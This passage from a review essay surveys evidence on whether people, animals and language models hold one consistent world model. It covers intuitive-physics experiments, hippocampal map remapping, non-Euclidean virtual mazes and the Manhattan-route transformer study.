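Battaglia and colleagues adjust the model with three numbers: how uncertain people are about each block's position, how strong any unseen push (such as a breeze) is, and how much heavier the heavy blocks are than the light ones. In the first experiment, 13 people rated 60 towers on a seven-point scale. The model fitted best with a position error of 20 percent of a block's shorter side and pushes about as strong as a light tap. Its predictions then had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for a simulation with no uncertainty. For example, one tower stands, but almost any small shift would bring it down. People rated it among the least stable, as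 the model with uncertainty predicted.

The same simulations can also predict other judgments. Ten people judged which way similar towers would fall. With the settings from the first experiment, the model came within 45 degrees of their average answer for 89 percent of the towers. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, a version that included weight had a correlation of 0.80 with people's stability ratings, compared with 0.63 for a version that left it out. In the last experiment, people imagined a bump to a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The model's correlation with their judgments was 0.89, and it dropped to 0.68 when the model left out obstacles fixed to the table's edges.

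People might instead use rules of thumb about shape, such as "tall towers fall". Battaglia and colleagues tested combinations of these rules, which predicted people's judgements less well in every experiment, even though the researchers tailored the combinations to each experiment. They add that a mind that used many such rules would also need a way to decide which rule suits which scene.

This is good evidence that people use one model to answer several kinds of question, at least about rigid blocks. But the researchers chose how to turn each question into a measurement on the simulation, and they made the imagined pushes stronger for the bumped table. The correlations are also for averages over people, and individuals may be less consistent. The variation in each person's ratings suggests that people run only three to seven simulations per judgement, and they may switch to rules of thumb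 when a simulation would take too long. The fit does not prove that people simulate at all. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that the mind has a resource specifically for physics, but leaves open whether it works by simulation or by a core set of general rules, either of which would count as one store.

### The same tube with water and with a ball

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) found in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems* that people often give different answers to two problems with the same physics, although a single engine should give the same answer to both. They laid a clear plastic tube, coiled one and a half times, flat on a table and asked 80 students to draw the path of a ball as it left the tube. The ball goes straight because nothing pushes it sideways once it is out, but many people draw a path that keeps curving.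 The students also drew the path of water sent through the same tube from a hose. Fifty-three drew a straight path for the water, but only 31 did for the ball.

Solving the water problem first did not clearly help students with the ball problem. Among the students who were right about the water, 58 percent of those who started with the water problem were also right about the ball, compared with 37 percent of those who started with the ball problem. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance among 53 people. A second experiment, with 81 students, added a problem about a rifle with a curved barrel, which the students knew mainly from cartoons and films. Students who did both familiar problems first were no better at the ball problem than students who started with it.

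Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people first look for a relevant memory, such as one of a twisted garden hose. If they find one, they use it without thinking about the physics in general terms. They fall back on their general ideas about motion, which are often wrong, only if they find no such memory. This would explain why training in physics was associated with correct answers about the ball in the second experiment but not about the water and the rifle.

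Studies of logical reasoning show a similar pattern. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must say which ones to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. Many choose A and 4, although the right cards are A and 7. People did far better on the same problem when it was about checking whether sealed envelopes carried the right stamp, but only if they were old enough to remember the British postal rule behind it.

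As with knowledge partitioning, a change in the answer doesn't necessarily mean that the person's beliefs contradict each other. One student, who had taken two years of physics at school and got As, said that bullets always go straight and that water leaves a hose straight however twisted the hose is, but imagined the ball following the tube's curve. Other students argued that water doesn't pick up a curve the way a solid ball does. This belief is wrong about physics but consistent, since a joint distribution can describe a world in which balls curve and water doesn't. But the students gave these reasons only after drawing the paths, and may have thought of them on the spot.

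### Catching a ball and drawing its path

*Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* (Smith, Battaglia and Vul, 2018) used the same object, a ball swinging on a cord, in three tasks, so differences between materials such as water and steel could not explain any differences in how people performed. In one task, the computer cut the cord and participants moved a bucket to catch the ball. In another, the bucket stayed still and participants chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would land in it. The screen hid the ball as it fell, so they had little chance to learn from watching. Finally, they drew on paper the path the ball would take if the cord were cut at each of four points in the swing.

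The researchers compared how people caught and released the ball with a model that applies Newton's laws under uncertainty, and with four mistaken rules, such as that the ball drops straight down. The Newtonian model best fitted 24 of the 32 participants, but only 7 of the 32 drew paths that were roughly right. Of the 24 people the Newtonian model fitted best, 12 drew the ball travelling in a straight line at an angle. None of the other eight drew the path implied by the mistaken rule that best fitted their catching and releasing.

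People seem to use the same model for catching and releasing. They tended to put the bucket too close to the middle of the screen when catching, and often overshot the bucket when releasing. The Newtonian model predicts both errors, because the same uncertainty affects the two tasks differently.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether people drew badly because they had only a still picture. They had 67 other people draw on a computer, about half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Watching did not make people more likely to draw the right curve, and it misled some of them about the top of the swing, where the ball stops for an instant and should fall straight down. Only 6 percent of those who had seen it move drew a straight fall, compared with 24 percent of those who hadn't.

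Smith and colleagues favor the explanation that people have two ways of thinking about physics and choose between them according to the task. Catching a ball takes a precise prediction, so running a simulation is worthwhile. Someone asked to draw the ball's path may think the general direction is enough, and reason in words that the ball is moving right and gravity pulls it down, so it will go down and to the right. They suggest testing this explanation by asking people for more precise drawings.

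But people may have a single simulator and read its output badly when they draw, since a few inaccurate points from a curved path can look like a straight line. Smith and colleagues consider this less likely because people also describe such motion wrongly in words, even when they haven't drawn anything. They also found that a person's catching on some trials predicted their catching on others (an average correlation of 0.52) much better than it predicted their drawings (0.17). However, participants drew each path only once, so nobody knows how well one set of drawings would predict a second. If people drew the same path several times, errors from a noisy reading should vary, while errors from a mistaken rule should repeat.

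The study's title claims more than its evidence supports. The experiments tested only one kind of motion, so they can't rule out that people also understand some parts of physics better than others. In the published abstract, the researchers claim only that these differences in understanding are not the sole cause of people's uneven performance.

### Judgements that break the rules of probability

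Two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Psychologists call the mistake of thinking otherwise the *conjunction fallacy*. In the best-known example, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, who cares about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) looked for this error in physical judgements. They showed 60 people short clips in which a pink ball fell towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the ball. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People rated each important scene twice, some time apart, once for how likely the pink ball was to end up on the grass and once for how likely it was to be hit by the cannonball and then end up on the grass. The average rating was 37 percent for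 the grass alone and 45 percent for the hit and the grass together.

A person who simulated the whole scene and counted outcomes could not make this error systematically. If the hit and the landing on grass both occur in 45 of 100 runs, the ball must land on grass in at least 45. Someone who ran new simulations for each question might sometimes rate the conjunction higher by chance, but its average rating over many scenes and people should not be higher.

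The error stayed at about seven percentage points when the researchers tried three wordings of the longer question with 180 people. They varied the wording in case people were misreading the question as "if the cannonball hits, how likely is the grass?", which can reasonably have a higher answer. One version asked how likely it was that "both will happen". With 100 more people and three new kinds of scene, the error ranged from about four to ten points. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* describes some set-ups in which it did not appear.

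This result is a more direct test than the tube and pendulum studies of whether people have one consistent picture. A student could consistently believe that water and balls move differently, but no joint distribution can produce both average ratings for the cannonball scenes.

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, think that a single engine can still explain the error, if people don't always simulate the whole scene. A question about the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so people may leave it out. A question about the hit forces them to include it. If H is the hit, G is landing on the grass and s is the probability that people include the cannonball, their rating for the grass alone should be

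P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G | H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(G | no H)] + (1 − s) × P(G | no H)

The rating for both events should be P(H) × P(G | H).

Suppose the pink ball is falling towards the hole and has only a 10 percent chance of landing on the grass if the cannonball misses it. The cannonball has an 80 percent chance of hitting the ball, and a hit gives the ball a 70 percent chance of landing on the grass. The probability that the ball is hit and lands on the grass is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent. In the full simulation, the probability that it lands on the grass, with or without a hit, is 58 percent. But if people leave out the cannonball 13 percent of the time when they judge this second probability, their average rating falls to about 52 percent. That is below the 56 percent for both events, so they seem to commit the fallacy.

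If the pink ball starts over the grass instead, leaving out the cannonball hardly matters, or even raises the rating for the grass, so the model predicts the error in only some scenes. Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes. Across all the scenes, people correctly rated the conjunction lower, by about six points, but in the four scenes most like the original ones they rated it nine points higher. The model fitted best when it assumed that people included the cannonball 87 percent of the time, and its predictions for the size of the error correlated with the results at 0.91. At two starting positions, it predicted little or no error but people made one.

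The researchers fed the model people's ratings of how likely the hit was, and how likely the grass was with and without the hit. So the experiment tests how people combine these judgements, not whether a simulator produced them. The answers of a person who reasoned entirely by rules and sometimes forgot the cannonball would fit the equation equally well. Bass and colleagues also can't tell whether everyone forgot the cannonball occasionally or a few people forgot it often.

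Even if they are right, their explanation is only partly consistent with the unified view. A simulation without the cannonball is in effect a smaller model of the scene, and its predictions conflict with those of the complete model. People would then have a single store of knowledge, but they would use more than one model drawn from it, and those models would not form a consistent picture.

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues suggest that simulation theories could also be defended if people combine their runs in a biased way. For example, someone who has run only a few simulations might sensibly move their estimate towards 50 percent, and move it further the fewer runs they have. Suppose they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to their results. For an event that happens in 30 percent of runs, their average estimate after seven runs would be 34 percent. For a conjunction that happens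 in 28 percent of runs, it would be 37 percent if the longer question left time for only three runs. But in *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, the same group questions whether the basic assumptions of simulation theories are plausible.

The ratings alone don't show why a person gives inconsistent answers. The person may have inconsistent models, may be combining a few noisy results from one model, or may be using only part of one model. Experiments could help distinguish these explanations. If people leave out the cannonball, reminding them of it just before they rate the grass should remove the error. If they run too few simulations, giving them more time should reduce the error. If the error remains after both changes, separate and inconsistent models become more likely.

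### Theories or pieces

Researchers who study how children learn science have argued for decades about a larger version of the same question. The psychologist Stella Vosniadou thinks that children build narrow, often wrong, but coherent theories. When she and William Brewer asked children about the shape of the Earth, some described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. This fits both what adults had told them and what they could see.

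Andrea diSessa, who studies science education, thinks that intuitive physics consists of many small pieces, such as the idea that more effort brings more result. Something in the situation brings a piece to mind, and the pieces need not agree with each other. This view is called "knowledge in pieces". For example, a vacuum cleaner's pitch rises when something blocks the nozzle, and people often explain that the motor is working harder. In fact the motor speeds up because it has less air to move. On diSessa's view, the obstacle and the louder, higher noise are enough to bring the idea about effort to mind, so people can give this explanation without applying a theory of motors.

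The two sides have tested their views on children's ideas of force. For *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002), Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou asked 105 Greek children, from kindergarten to ninth grade, whether forces were acting on various objects, such as stones that were large or small, still or moving. They could assign nearly 90 percent of the children to one of a few consistent meanings of "force". Some children, for instance, thought of force as something inside big, heavy objects. Others thought an object acquires force when someone sets it moving.

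DiSessa, Nicole Gillespie and Jennifer Esterly repeated much of this study with American students in *Coherence versus Fragmentation in the Development of the Concept of Force* (2004), but did not find the same consistency. They also asked about new situations, and students' answers changed systematically with features that the Greek study had not considered. Even students who seemed to share one meaning of force disagreed about the new situations.

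Some of the disagreement comes from scoring, because the same children can look coherent or fragmented depending on how many mismatches with a theory the researchers allow. For example, a test might have ten yes/no questions and seven possible theories, each of which predicts a particular set of answers. If a child counts as consistent only when all ten answers match one theory, a guesser has less than a 1 percent chance of passing, but a child who has one of the theories and answers in line with it 90 percent of the time has only about a 35 percent chance. If the researchers allow two mismatches, about 93 percent of such children pass, but so may up to 38 percent of guessers.

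The choice of questions also matters, because a child with many unconnected pieces of knowledge may use the same one every time if all the questions are about stones on level ground. DiSessa and colleagues argue that "coherent" and "fragmented" are too vague, and that researchers should specify the range of situations in which an idea applies and how its parts are related.

The systematic changes in the students' answers are better evidence for diSessa's view than a low pass rate would be, because careless mistakes wouldn't vary with the features of the situation. But the changes don't rule out that the students hold a more complicated theory in which those features matter. A researcher could test this by asking the students whether each feature should make a difference. If a student says a feature shouldn't matter but their answers still change with it, their pieces of knowledge don't fit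 together.

### Old ideas that remain

Children's early ideas about the world can persist after they learn the science that contradicts them. In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked adults with many years of science education to judge statements as true or false as fast as they could. Some statements had the same answer in science and in naive thinking, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", while others had different answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". People were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten subjects tested, which ranged from fractions and mechanics to germs and evolution.

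The two example statements have the same form, so length and grammar can't easily explain the delay. Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that the earlier theories survive alongside the scientific ones. If so, people store more than one model of the same subject. Someone who used only the scientific model in a science test would have no reason to slow down when the earlier one implied a different answer, so the delay suggests that both models are active at once and compete.

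Someone can remember a theory without believing it, as a historian of astronomy remembers the theory that the sun goes round the Earth. The delay alone is therefore weak evidence of contradictory beliefs. The errors are stronger evidence, because they suggest that people sometimes still use the old theory to answer. But people were answering under time pressure, and many would presumably have corrected themselves if given a moment longer.

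### Models built for the occasion

The studies so far are mostly about which existing model people use. People may also make a small new model for each problem, and research on planning suggests how they might choose what to include. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Mark Ho, David Abel and colleagues had participants navigate on-screen mazes with several obstacles, then report how aware they had been of each obstacle.

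Ho and colleagues propose that people plan with a simplified version of the maze, and choose the version that gives the best balance between a good plan and little to think about:

value of a simplified model = how well its plan works in the real maze − cost of keeping its details in mind

For example, suppose a maze has seven obstacles but only two of them are in the way. Someone who considers just those two will find a route of 12 steps, and considering all seven wouldn't produce a shorter one. Someone who ignores all the obstacles will bump into one and need 18 steps. If keeping an obstacle in mind takes as much effort as half a step, the total effort is equal to 13 steps with two obstacles, 15.5 with seven and 18 with none. The best model therefore contains only two obstacles, although the person can see all seven.

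People's reports of what they had noticed matched the model's predictions. The result fits Manheim's restaurant argument, in which people compare reviews instead of simulating the dinner, but adds a rule for what to leave out. It does not explain how people find the right simplification. Comparing every possible simplification of the maze would take much more work than planning with all seven obstacles, so people must have an easier way to guess what will matter.

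Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest one in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. In their system, a language model, which has broad knowledge but may not use it consistently, identifies what is relevant to a question and writes a small probabilistic program about it. The system then calculates the answer from that program using the rules of probability.

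Suppose people hear that a canoe team lost a race it usually wins, and that one of the paddlers had eaten bad shellfish the night before. Few of them already have a model that covers both canoeing and shellfish. But because they know that food poisoning makes people weak and that weak paddlers are slow, they can build one with variables for the team's strength, the paddler's illness and the result. In this model, the illness partly explains the defeat, so they should lower their opinion of the team less than they otherwise would.

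Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about sports, some of which introduced unexpected details of this kind. Its answers were closer to people's judgements than those of the same language model used alone, whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first. This supports the idea that people reason with small, consistent models. However, the system learned what is relevant from text that people wrote, so it may choose similar variables to people even if they build their models quite differently.

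Building models on demand is a third option besides a single unified model and a collection of stored local ones. The agent has one store of broad knowledge, but the model it uses is local and may last only as long as the problem. Lewis's atlas already contained separate maps for the street and the train, whereas an agent that builds on demand draws a new map each time from what it can remember. It also differs from an agent with a sparse causal model, which has a complete joint distribution and consults part of it. When an agent builds on demand, the small model has to be consistent, but the store it draws on does not.

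A person's models can each be coherent and still disagree with one another. The person who leaves out the cannonball when thinking about the grass, but includes it when thinking about the hit, has built two such models of the same scene. On this view, fragmentation can arise with each new question, without any permanent division in memory.

This theory and a theory of separately stored models make different predictions about transfer. Suppose someone explains to the students with the coiled tube that a moving object goes straight unless something pushes it. If they store a separate model for each kind of object, they would have to correct their models of balls, marbles and so on one by one. If they build models on demand, one correction should be enough for any object, provided that the new problem reminds them of it. An experimenter could ask them a month later about a marble leaving a curved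 gutter, and hint to half of them that the earlier lesson might be useful. If the hint makes a large difference, the students had the knowledge but had left it out of their model.

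## Recordings from the brain and studies of navigation

In studies of reasoning, researchers can only infer people's models from their answers and drawings, but in studies of navigation they can also record the brain cells that track an animal's location. Navigation is also a good test because every place has a fixed distance and direction from every other place, so it is clear what a single consistent map would look like. An animal could have that map, or it could have a separate map of each room and know only which doors connect them.

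### Cells that map a space

A *place cell*, in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's *place field*. Different cells have different fields, so which cells are firing indicates where the animal is. A *grid cell*, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells probably rely on *path integration*, which means working out position by adding up one's own movements. Each head direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction.

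When an animal enters a different setting, its place cells often *remap*: each cell's firing field may move or disappear, so the cells together form a different map. Derdikman and Moser (2010) therefore describe the brain as representing space with many rapidly interacting maps. But separate maps of two boxes that an animal never walks between need not conflict, just as two pages of an atlas need not. Connected spaces are more revealing, because a grid cell's firing pattern can either continue through a doorway or start again on the other side.

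### A pattern that breaks into pieces

In 2009, Dori Derdikman and colleagues recorded grid cells in rats in an open arena and in a hairpin maze, where walls force the rat to zigzag through parallel alleys. The cells fired in their usual triangular pattern in the open arena, but in the maze the pattern broke into pieces. *Probabilistic Learning by Rodent Grid Cells* reports that these pieces repeated in alternate alleys and depended on the direction the rat was running.

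According to *Head direction maps remain stable despite grid map fragmentation*, head direction cells responded to the same directions in the maze as in the open, so the rats were still oriented. Cells that respond to both position and direction lost their grid pattern in the maze but kept their preferred direction. The rats' representation of direction therefore stayed unified while their grid map of position broke up.

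The rats' repeating grid patterns are weaker evidence for a separate map of each alley than they seem, because they are also compatible with a single map. *Probabilistic Learning by Rodent Grid Cells* simulated a learner that has only one map and no way of switching between maps, and its grid pattern also broke up in the hairpin maze. When the simulation and the rats ran in the same direction, the simulation's pattern of similarity between alleys correlated with the rats' pattern at 0.92 and 0.95.

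Place cells can show similar repetition. In *Place Field Repetition and Purely Local Remapping in a Multicompartment Environment*, Spiers, Hayman and colleagues (2013) recorded from rats in a space with four compartments and found cells that fired at the same spot in several compartments. When the environment changed, the cells remapped only locally, as we would expect if the rats could revise their map of one compartment without revising the rest.

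### Two rooms that become one map

Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, found that such repetition can disappear with experience. They recorded 85 grid cells in eight rats that foraged in two identical black rooms, each 90 cm square, joined by a corridor. Each rat had up to 20 sessions, at most one a day. Halfway through every session, the researchers swapped the two rooms and rotated the floor so that the rats could not use smells or scratches to identify which room they were in.

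The researchers compared each cell's firing with two ideal patterns. In the local pattern, the grid restarts in the same way in each room. In the global pattern, one grid covers both rooms. For example, a cell might have firing spots 50 cm apart along a straight line and fire 10 cm and 60 cm from the left wall of the left room. If the pattern is local, the cell will also fire 10 cm and 60 cm from the left wall of the right room. If the pattern is global, the next two spots will be 110 cm and 160 cm from the left wall of the left room. The right room starts at 90 cm, so these spots are 20 cm and 70 cm into it.

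In the first five sessions, only the local pattern fitted the recordings better than chance, but in the last five, only the global pattern did. By then the firing also stayed with the location when the researchers swapped the rooms, so the rats were not relying on an overlooked mark.

The parts of the rooms nearest the corridor fitted the global pattern better than the furthest parts. This suggests that the rats linked the rooms by path integration, since its errors build up as an animal walks further from the door.

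Recording the same cell for weeks is hard, so most of this evidence compares cells recorded early with different cells recorded late. Grid patterns differ in scale across the entorhinal cortex, and the electrodes moved deeper over time, so the change could have come from sampling different cells. But Carpenter and colleagues found the same shift among cells of a single scale, and within one group of related cells in one rat. They also followed one cell for 15 sessions, and its firing spots seemed to move gradually. Firing in the corridor was too irregular to analyse, so the evidence for a single map comes from how the patterns in the two rooms line up. However, the only border cell (a cell that responds to walls) they recorded in a late session still fired the same way in both rooms.

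This is the clearest evidence so far that local models can become a unified one. At first the rats used the same local map for both rooms, but later they had a single map that covered both rooms and represented them as different places. This happened even though the rats were only foraging and had no obvious need to tell the rooms apart. Whether an animal uses one model or many can therefore depend on how long it has known a place.

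The grid patterns in the hairpin maze and the two rooms may have the same explanation. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* reports simulations in which the same network produced a broken pattern in a hairpin maze and separate patterns in two connected rooms that later became one. The model also predicts that removing the wall between two rooms should merge their grid patterns.

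### Remapping as a guess about context

An animal could also learn to tell two places apart by giving each its own map. *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference* (Sanders, Wilson and Gershman, 2020) describes an experiment in which rats spent alternate sessions in a square box and a circular one, both in the same spot in the laboratory. At first, the rats' place cells formed much the same map in each box. The maps became different only after long experience, although the boxes had looked different from the start.

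Sanders and colleagues explain this as context inference. They assume the animal has one map for each context (or "hidden state") and uses each map in proportion to how probable its context is. With the Chinese restaurant process as its prior, the animal needs a lot of evidence before it treats the square and the circle as two contexts. When it is unsure, only some of its cells should change, and researchers often see this *partial remapping*. As with fear learning in rats, several such maps can still be coherent.

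The simpler alternative is that an animal changes maps whenever its surroundings change by more than a fixed amount. The two theories make different predictions about animals with different histories. Suppose two rats each visit a box 20 times. The box has a white card on the wall, and the card's width varies between visits. The width averages 30 cm for both rats, but its standard deviation is 1 cm for the first rat and 10 cm for the second. Both rats then find a card 45 cm wide. Under the simpler theory they should react alike, because the new card is 15 cm wider than the average for both.

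Under the inference theory, only the first rat should remap. For that rat, the new card's width is 15 standard deviations from the average, so the rat is almost certainly in a new box. For the second rat, the difference is 1.5 standard deviations. If every width up to a metre is equally likely in a new box, a card of this width is about 1.3 times as probable in the old box. With α = 1, the prior odds also favour the old box by 20 to 1, so the probability of a new box is about 4 percent.

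A similar result had already appeared as a preprint when Sanders and colleagues published this prediction. Such a result would count against a fixed threshold, but a rat would also keep its old map if it had simply learned to ignore an unreliable card.

Their theory also addresses conflicting results from two laboratories that tested rats in boxes with shapes between a square and a circle. In one laboratory, the rats' place cells switched between two distinct maps. In the other, the maps for the square and the circle still overlapped, and cells varied in how they responded to the shapes in between. Sanders and colleagues predict that a single laboratory could get both results by testing early and late in training. That would be a good test because it would avoid the many other differences between laboratories. Sanders and colleagues also attribute some differences between animals to α, which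 again raises the problem of choosing its value after seeing the results.

An agent can have several maps without storing each one separately. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* describes artificial networks trained to track both a position and a hidden context. Each network represented the two in separate dimensions of its activity, so neither interfered with the other. It therefore had a distinct map for each context but a single set of parameters.

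### Maps that split with learning

Recent recordings show maps dividing as animals learn. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) followed thousands of hippocampal cells in each of 11 mice over several weeks. The mice ran along two virtual tracks that differed only in where they could get water and in a wall pattern near the start, which showed whether the water was at the nearer or the farther spot. After passing the pattern, a mouse had to remember it, because the walls ahead looked the same on both tracks.

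At first, the cells responded similarly wherever the tracks looked alike. With training, their activity on the two tracks became almost unrelated in the stretches before the water, even though the walls there were identical. In most mice, it stayed similar at the start and end, where the mouse had no information about which track would come next. So the mice had separate maps only for the stretches where the earlier pattern mattered, and used a shared map for the rest.

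The mice could also reuse this structure. When Sun and colleagues gave three trained mice new pairs of wall patterns, the mice learned each pair in about 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original pair. Neural activity along the rest of the track stayed much the same. Of the models tested, only a form of hidden Markov model consistently separated the parts of the track in the same order as the mice. Other networks learned to predict what came next just as well without separating the parts, so accurate prediction alone does not explain why the mice separated them.

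Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation*, recorded grid cells instead, in 15 mice that spent ten days learning a virtual track with eight landmarks. In the mice that learned well, the position represented by the grid cells jumped at landmarks, and the jumps were larger in the last four days than in the first three. The map had become more fragmented, the opposite of what happened in the two rooms, yet the researchers could work out the animal's position from its cells more accurately than before.

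The growing fragmentation may be a side effect of learning rather than an aid to it. The researchers' simulation reproduced the fragmentation when there was a short delay in how connections between the hippocampus and the grid cells changed. Without the delay, learning still improved the estimate of position, but the shifts that fragment the map did not occur.

Chen and colleagues contrast their result with the earlier finding that map fragments fuse in connected rooms. Nobody has shown why the results differ. The mice ran in one direction past distinctive landmarks, whereas the rats wandered freely through rooms that looked the same. The rats could also use their physical movement to work out how the rooms were related, while the mice ran through a virtual environment.

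### Impossible mazes

Researchers can put people in virtual spaces that no consistent map could represent, as William Warren and colleagues did in *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017). *Metric information in cognitive maps* describes how participants wore headsets and walked through a virtual hedge maze with two invisible "wormholes". Anyone who entered one was instantly moved to another part of the maze and turned 90 degrees relative to it, but felt as if they were walking normally. Only one of 50 participants reported anything odd about the space.

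Participants learned where objects were in the maze, and they learned to get around it at least as well as people in an ordinary maze. In one test, the walls vanished and participants had to walk straight from one object to where they thought another was. But the wormholes strongly affected these shortcuts, and when participants sketched the maze, they put some objects in the wrong order. Warren and colleagues concluded that people rely less on a *cognitive map*, which has one consistent set of distances and directions, than on a *cognitive graph*.

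In a cognitive graph, places are points and the paths between them are links, which may include rough distances and angles. These distances and angles need not be consistent with each other, and north in one area may differ from north in another, as it did for Lewis in Princeton. Researchers have since asked a similar question about a language model trained on routes through Manhattan.

*Metric information in cognitive maps* uses the same data to examine whether people instead have a single flat map with systematic distortions. Such a map would be wrong about the maze but consistent with itself. An experimenter could distinguish it from a graph by asking people for shortcuts between three objects, A, B and C. On any flat map, however distorted, the arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must end where they began. In a graph, they may leave a gap, just as the office manager's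 three estimates did not fit together. People's shortcuts are imprecise, so the experimenter would have to look for a gap that was the same each time.

People may also use maps and graphs together. In Muryy and Glennerster's (2021) *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, people searched for coloured spheres in virtual labyrinths. In an ordinary labyrinth, a rule of taking the shortest route best predicted where they turned. In labyrinths with wormholes, a rule of repeating choices that had worked before was the best predictor, and people relied on those choices more with three wormholes than with one. So people may use a map but switch to remembered choices when it doesn't work.

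A smaller impossibility gives a different result. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, tested 64 people in two virtual rooms side by side. For half of them, the rooms secretly overlapped by a metre, so their combined size was larger than the space that contained them. None of these people mentioned the overlap afterwards. When they placed the eight objects on a plan, their layouts were close to the ordinary one, which they had never seen, with nearly square rooms that did not overlap. McAvan and McNamara conclude that these people had formed a consistent but incorrect cognitive map.

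Other results from the same experiment fit this conclusion less well. When the objects were invisible, people in the overlapping rooms walked to the right spots about as accurately as the others, with average errors of 34 and 32 cm. They then had to imagine standing at one object and facing a second, and point to a third. On some of these questions, the correct directions in the two layouts were nearly opposite. Someone who relied entirely on the ordinary layout should have been wrong by almost 180 degrees, but the average error was 82, close to the 90 expected from guessing. McAvan and McNamara suggest that people have consistent maps of small areas within a larger, inconsistent map.

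The two experiments are compatible if people try to form a single map and succeed when the conflict is small. They could remove a metre of overlap by remembering each room as slightly narrower, but no similar adjustment would fit a wormhole that turns a person by 90 degrees into a single map.

### From places to other knowledge

Some of these findings probably extend beyond space. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) had mice choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, a task with no map to learn. The mice needed the ventral part of the hippocampus to infer the hidden context, and cells there distinguished the two contexts, so the hippocampus seems to represent contexts as well as places. However, Tabas and colleagues list both place-cell remapping and activity in the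 prefrontal cortex as candidates for how the brain infers context.

The merging of maps is harder to generalise to other kinds of knowledge. A rat could measure how far apart the two rooms were by walking along the corridor between them, but most knowledge has no equivalent of that corridor. Nothing in daily life will automatically show someone who knows about hormones and chess how the two subjects are related. Even where subjects overlap, as they do for the economist and the environmentalist, the two people may disagree about how to compare their predictions.

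## Tests of whether AI models hold one consistent picture

A large language model learns about hormones, chess and the streets of Manhattan through the same training task and stores what it learns in the same set of parameters. We can't assume that a rat or a physics student has a single store like this. But the model may still lack one consistent picture, because a single set of parameters can produce answers that, taken together, are inconsistent with any joint probability distribution.

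One way to test whether a model holds one consistent picture is to compare answers that should agree. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo sit in a row of three seats, numbered from left to right. A model could be told either that Ana is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2, or that Cleo is in seat 3 and Ana is to the left of Ben. Both descriptions imply the same seating order, so the model should accept and reject the same further statements after either one.

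Researchers can also test a model by changing the situation slightly. Someone with a street map can plan a new route when a road is closed, but someone who has only memorised a list of turns is lost once they leave the route.

Researchers can also examine an artificial network's internal activity, usually with a *probe*. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict some fact, such as a car's position, from that activity. If its predictions are accurate, the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it.

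*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes similar tests for AI agents, which act over many steps. For example, an experimenter could insert a fact that contradicts a later one and see whether the agent notices, or change an irrelevant detail and see whether its response stays the same. The paper describes the procedures but leaves the experiments to future work.

### Directions without a map

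The best-known test concerns directions in Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, only on routes through the city. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "east, north, north". The city had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes between taxi pickups and drop-offs, another from routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from random wandering.

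On journeys the networks had not seen before, 96 to 99 percent of their routes were possible. The shortest-route network found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. A probe could also recover the car's position from each network's activity in more than 90 percent of cases.

However, a model's ability to choose legal moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will choose a legal next move in more than 99 percent of positions.

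A better test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so any turns that can follow one can also follow the other. The shortest-route network allowed the same turns after both routes in only about 10 percent of cases, the traffic network in 5 percent and the random-route network in 50 percent. The test is strict. It counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability of at least 1 percent, so a turn given 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other counts as a disagreement.

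The researchers also drew a map from each network's directions, adding a false street only when they could not fit the directions to real streets. The random-route network's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this map, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

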